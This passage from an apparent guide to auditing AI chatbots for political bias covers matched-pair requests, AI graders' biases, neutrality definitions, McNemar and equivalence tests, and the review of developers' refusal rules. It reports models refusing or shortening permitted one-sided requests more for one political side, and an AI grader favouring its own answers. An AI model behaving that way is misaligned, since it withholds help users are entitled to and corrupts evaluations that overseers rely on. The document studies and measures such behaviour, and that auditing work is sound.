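Repeating the same request is also no substitute for writing new ones. *Clash of Languages* found that wording accounted for 88% of the variation, and still 86.8% when the models' temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the answers, was set to zero. Ten passages per combination gave stable results for the study as a whole, but not for one model in one language on one topic. An auditor with the budget for more answers should therefore spend most of it on new pairs.

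### Graders with politics of their own

The graders should not know which model wrote an answer or what the auditor expects to find, just as the judges in the Princeton audit did not know which answers were personalised. Hiding an answer's political side from them is much harder, since they can usually recognise an essay against a higher minimum wage from its first line.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models for bias between countries in international conflicts, offers a partial solution. The researchers masked the countries' identities in a subset of prompts and answers, then had two models from different developers score them again. Masking changed the scores only slightly. The main judge, a Claude model, never graded its own family because the study tested no Anthropic models. Two people also assessed 50 pairs of answers without seeing the models' scores, and agreed reasonably well with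 the main judge. An auditor of US politics could mask the names of parties and politicians in the same way.

Using several graders does not remove a bias they share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges that had ranged from left to right in the researchers' initial tests: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1. The judges scored three control answers on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5. The judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, so comparing their scores would not have revealed their shared error in where they placed the centre.

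One balanced answer is weak evidence, because it may have leaned slightly left. An auditor could easily use dozens of control answers that people from both parties had accepted as balanced. Control answers also matter for matched pairs, because graders who find a right-leaning essay more extreme than an equally forceful left-leaning one may also mark it as less helpful.

Graders can also favour their own work or misread the instructions. When *Clash of Languages* compared three graders on the same pairs, Cohere's Command-A rated its own answers even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two did. It also seems to have read the refusal scale backwards, since its scores tended to fall where the others' rose. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had neither problem, but it tended to accept any substantial text as help. The researchers read 12 pairs in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash had found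 unequal help and GPT-5.4-mini had not, and they agreed with Gemini on 11. One kind of failure GPT-5.4-mini missed was a response that listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each of them.

The same study's grading template labels the supportive request "dialogue_a" and the opposing one "dialogue_b". If the judge tended to prefer the first answer, the models would look biased towards the supportive side. Such a preference probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models also refused opposing requests 2.86 times as often, and the researchers counted those refusals by searching for typical phrases, not by asking a judge. An auditor can control for answer order by having each grader score every pair twice, once in each order.

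AI graders also need checking against people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three models and three volunteers rate the political slant of 100 answers. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the volunteers', which means they account for about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings. The researchers deliberately used the condition in which the models agreed least with each other, so the usual correlation may be higher. But the volunteers came from the researchers' own lab and may not be typical of the public. A correlation of this size is useful for comparing averages over hundreds of answers, but too weak to settle a dispute about a single answer.

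In the invented audit, two models from different developers grade every pair in both orders. Four people, two from each party, then grade every pair the models disagree on and a random 100 of the rest. A smaller check can be misleading. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, the Post's critic reviewed 30 answers without seeing the grader's labels and agreed with all 30. This is encouraging, but a perfect result on 30 answers is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

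### Removing the definition of neutrality

Graders usually receive a definition of neutrality, and its wording could decide the result. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested whether it does. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, and xAI presents it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. The study covered 1,394 politicians who had served in government and had articles in both encyclopedias. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 each rated every article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

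Overall, the judges rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. However, the prompt's definition of neutrality was based on Wikipedia's own policy (for example, presenting significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally"), which might have given Wikipedia an advantage.

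Vlahos and colleagues therefore removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 randomly chosen pairs of articles, or 800 ratings. The judges gave exactly the same label in 86.25% of cases and the same direction (favourable, unfavourable or neutral) in 93.8%. The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on the definition.

The test supports this conclusion but was fairly mild. The shorter prompt kept part of the definition, describing a neutral article as having "balanced treatment of controversies" and a neutral tone. The models were probably also trained on Wikipedia's policy and may apply it whenever someone asks about an encyclopedia's neutrality. A harder test would replace the definition with a rival one, such as equal space for each major viewpoint regardless of its prominence.

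The judges rated each article only once with each prompt, so some of the 110 changed labels may reflect chance rather than the missing definition. The gap between the encyclopedias is only about nine percentage points, so it could have shrunk or grown even though most labels stayed the same. An auditor who repeats this check should report the gap with and without the definition, as well as the share of labels that match.

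The choice of judge mattered far more. With the same definition, Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. All four judges gave the same label only 24% of the time, and their agreement was 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, well below the 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues required of their human experts. But every judge, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The comparison between the encyclopedias is therefore more dependable than the share of articles rated as biased, which depends heavily on how strict the judges are.

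Vlahos and colleagues argue that because even Grok rated Grokipedia as more biased, the bias must be in the articles, not the judges. Grok's ratings are good evidence against simple favouritism, but they can't rule out a bias that all four judges share. The researchers had not compared the judges' ratings with human ratings.

### Testing for a difference

The invented audit's graders produce the following results.

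| | Right-leaning request got full help | Right-leaning request got less |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning request got full help | 340 pairs | 36 pairs |
| Left-leaning request got less | 16 pairs | 8 pairs |

The model gave full help to 376 of the left-leaning requests (94%) and 356 of the right-leaning ones (89%), a gap of 5 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor uses the McNemar test, which is designed for matched pairs. It ignores the 348 pairs in which both requests got the same treatment, because they don't show which side the model favours. If the model had no preference, each of the other 52 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let b be the 36 pairs that favour the left and c the 16 that favour the right. The test statistic is

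χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (36 − 16)² / (36 + 16) = 7.69

An unbiased model would produce a statistic at least this large only about 0.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.006). *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions of the test. It advises against the "exact conditional" version, the traditional choice for small samples, because it misses too many real differences. It recommends the mid-p version, which is easy to calculate and gives p ≈ 0.005 here. In the 9,595 scenarios examined, mid-p never exceeded the intended 5% rate of false alarms.

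The auditor should also report a confidence interval, which shows how large the gap could plausibly be. For n pairs, the 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives about 1.5 to 8.5 points. The model therefore fails the equal-treatment standard, although the true gap could be fairly small.

How serious the gap seems depends on how the auditor expresses it. Right-leaning requests got full help 95% as often as left-leaning ones (89% against 94%), which sounds like a minor difference. But they also fell short 83% more often (11% against 6%). *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ratio of successes can look fair when the ratio of failures does not. Percentage points avoid this problem because the gap is 5 points for both successes and failures.

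### Judging the reasons

The developer now gives a reason for each of the 52 differences. Reviewers receive the reasons in random order, with the names of parties and politicians masked. They decide whether each reason is admissible and whether the model would apply it if the sides were swapped.

The auditor can help answer the second question with an experiment. Suppose the model declined to write a right-leaning speech and gave the user's request for an invented quotation as its reason. The auditor adds the same requirement to the left-leaning request and sends it again. If the model writes that speech, its stated reason fails the swap test.

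The reviewers accept the reasons for 22 of the 36 differences that favoured the left and 8 of the 16 that favoured the right. In one case they reject, the model had shortened an essay against a higher minimum wage because it was "too one-sided". The user had asked for one side, and the model had written the essay in favour at full length.

Each accepted reason also points to a flaw in the pair. If only one request called for an invented quotation, the two requests differed in more than viewpoint, and the auditor should rewrite and rerun them. With 400 pairs, a 5-point gap is only 20 pairs. If the auditor had accidentally put such a flaw into 20 right-leaning requests and no left-leaning ones, a fair model could have produced the whole gap.

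Rewriting can't fix every mismatch between paired requests. For example, opposing requests about whether a well-tested vaccine is safe can't be equally well supported. The auditor should keep a few such pairs but label them in advance, and include false claims that are popular on each side.

The auditor then counts the 30 justified differences as equal treatment, so the total stays at 400 pairs. That leaves 14 unexplained differences that favour the left and 8 that favour the right, a gap of 1.5 points. The McNemar statistic falls to 1.64, with a p-value of about 0.20.

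### Why a small gap does not prove equality

A p-value of 0.20 means that an unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The auditor can't rule out chance, but can't rule out bias either. A developer could get a similarly inconclusive result for almost any model by testing only 20 pairs. Researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of no difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence only because a test found no significant difference.

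To support a claim of equality, the auditor needs an equivalence test. This starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as a chosen margin, and asks whether the data rule that out. In practice, Watson and colleagues explain, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, and each allows a 5% error.)

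Here the 90% interval runs from about −0.4 to 3.4 points, and a negative number means the model favours the right. With a margin of 5 points, the model passes because the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. With a margin of 2 points, it fails because the true gap could be as large as 3.4. This failure means the audit was too small to tell whether the gap is within 2 points, not that the gap is larger than that.

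From the start, 400 pairs were likely to be too few for a 2-point margin. A perfectly fair model with this many unexplained differences would fail about nine times in ten because the interval would be too wide. The auditor would need roughly 1,200 pairs to give such a model an 80% chance of passing, and more than 13,000 to give the same chance to a model with a true gap of 1.5 points. It is best to do this calculation before writing the pairs.

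Choosing the margin is an ethical judgement. For illustration, Watson and colleagues borrow the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidance, under which selecting one group less than 80% as often as another may prompt an investigation. They also cite criticism of machine-learning researchers for treating this starting point as a pass mark, and say that the margin should fit the use. If a chatbot receives 50 million political requests from each side, a 2-point gap means a million extra poor answers for one side. A 5-point margin therefore seems generous for a widely used model. The auditor should publish the interval so that readers can apply a different margin.

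### Forty topics at once

An overall gap can conceal biases that cancel out, such as favouring the left on immigration and the right on policing. The obvious solution is to test each topic separately, but this creates a new problem. If the auditor runs 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.00125. With only ten pairs per topic, a topic's mid-p value could fall below that threshold only if all ten pairs favoured the same side. The auditor could instead test a few broad groups of topics chosen in advance, or treat the single-topic results as provisional and retest the suspicious topics on new pairs.

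In the Grokipedia audit, the choice of correction for multiple tests affects which results count as significant. Vlahos and colleagues tested whether nine features of politicians' parties predicted the difference between the two encyclopedias' portrayals. Four had uncorrected p-values below 0.05. Economic position and support for LGBT equality were both below 0.001, support for women's equality at work was at 0.018, and commitment to political pluralism was at 0.020. The Bonferroni threshold for nine tests is about 0.0056, so only the first two would remain significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, would keep all four. This less strict method makes sense for choosing topics to investigate further, but an agency deciding whether to cancel a contract should use Bonferroni.

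A result is also more convincing if several models show it. All 11 models in *Clash of Languages* did worst on the same three topics, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But their prompts were all built from the same phrases, so if the phrases for a topic were badly matched, every model would have been affected. Only testing new pairs on those topics could rule that out.

### Auditing the rule itself

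The developer's reasons explain 3.5 of the original 5 points. They excused 22 refusals or partial answers to right-leaning requests and 8 to left-leaning ones. Under *McCullen*, this unequal effect would not by itself make a rule discriminatory. The reviewers also found that the model applied the reasons consistently. But they judged only the reasons the developer offered, and the choice of reasons can favour one side, just as a platform's choice of topics to police can.

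The auditor should therefore find out who wrote the list, when, and from what examples. If the developer based the list on user complaints, and most came from progressives, it will mainly cover the faults that progressives notice. The same problem can arise if the developer asked only its own staff which requests worried them.

The auditor then looks for reasons missing from the developer's list. Suppose the list lets a model decline to present as fact any claim that contradicts health agencies or election officials, but doesn't mention claims that contradict energy or food-safety agencies. The auditor drafts a more general reason covering all these bodies. The reviewers apply it to the whole set of requests, including those where the model fully helped both sides.

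They find that the general reason would also have justified declining 15 left-leaning requests and one right-leaning request that the model fulfilled. One of the 15 was for an essay claiming that nuclear power kills more people than coal. With these included, the reasons would justify 23 refusals on each side, and the unequal effect would disappear. Since the model had applied the original list correctly, the effect came from the developer's decision to restrict some false claims and not others.

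The audit should not aim for equal totals, because one side may make more requests that deserve a refusal. The split of 22 to 8 would be much easier to defend if the auditor had tried a dozen plausible omissions and found that they affected both sides about equally. The auditor might also look only for omissions that point in one direction. To prevent this, people from both parties should propose reasons before they see the results, and the auditor should test every admissible proposal.

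The developer can adopt the general reason or drop the narrower one. It could also argue that false claims about vaccines and elections do more harm than false claims about energy. In that case, the model should be equally willing to write a right-leaning essay claiming that wind turbines cause cancer.
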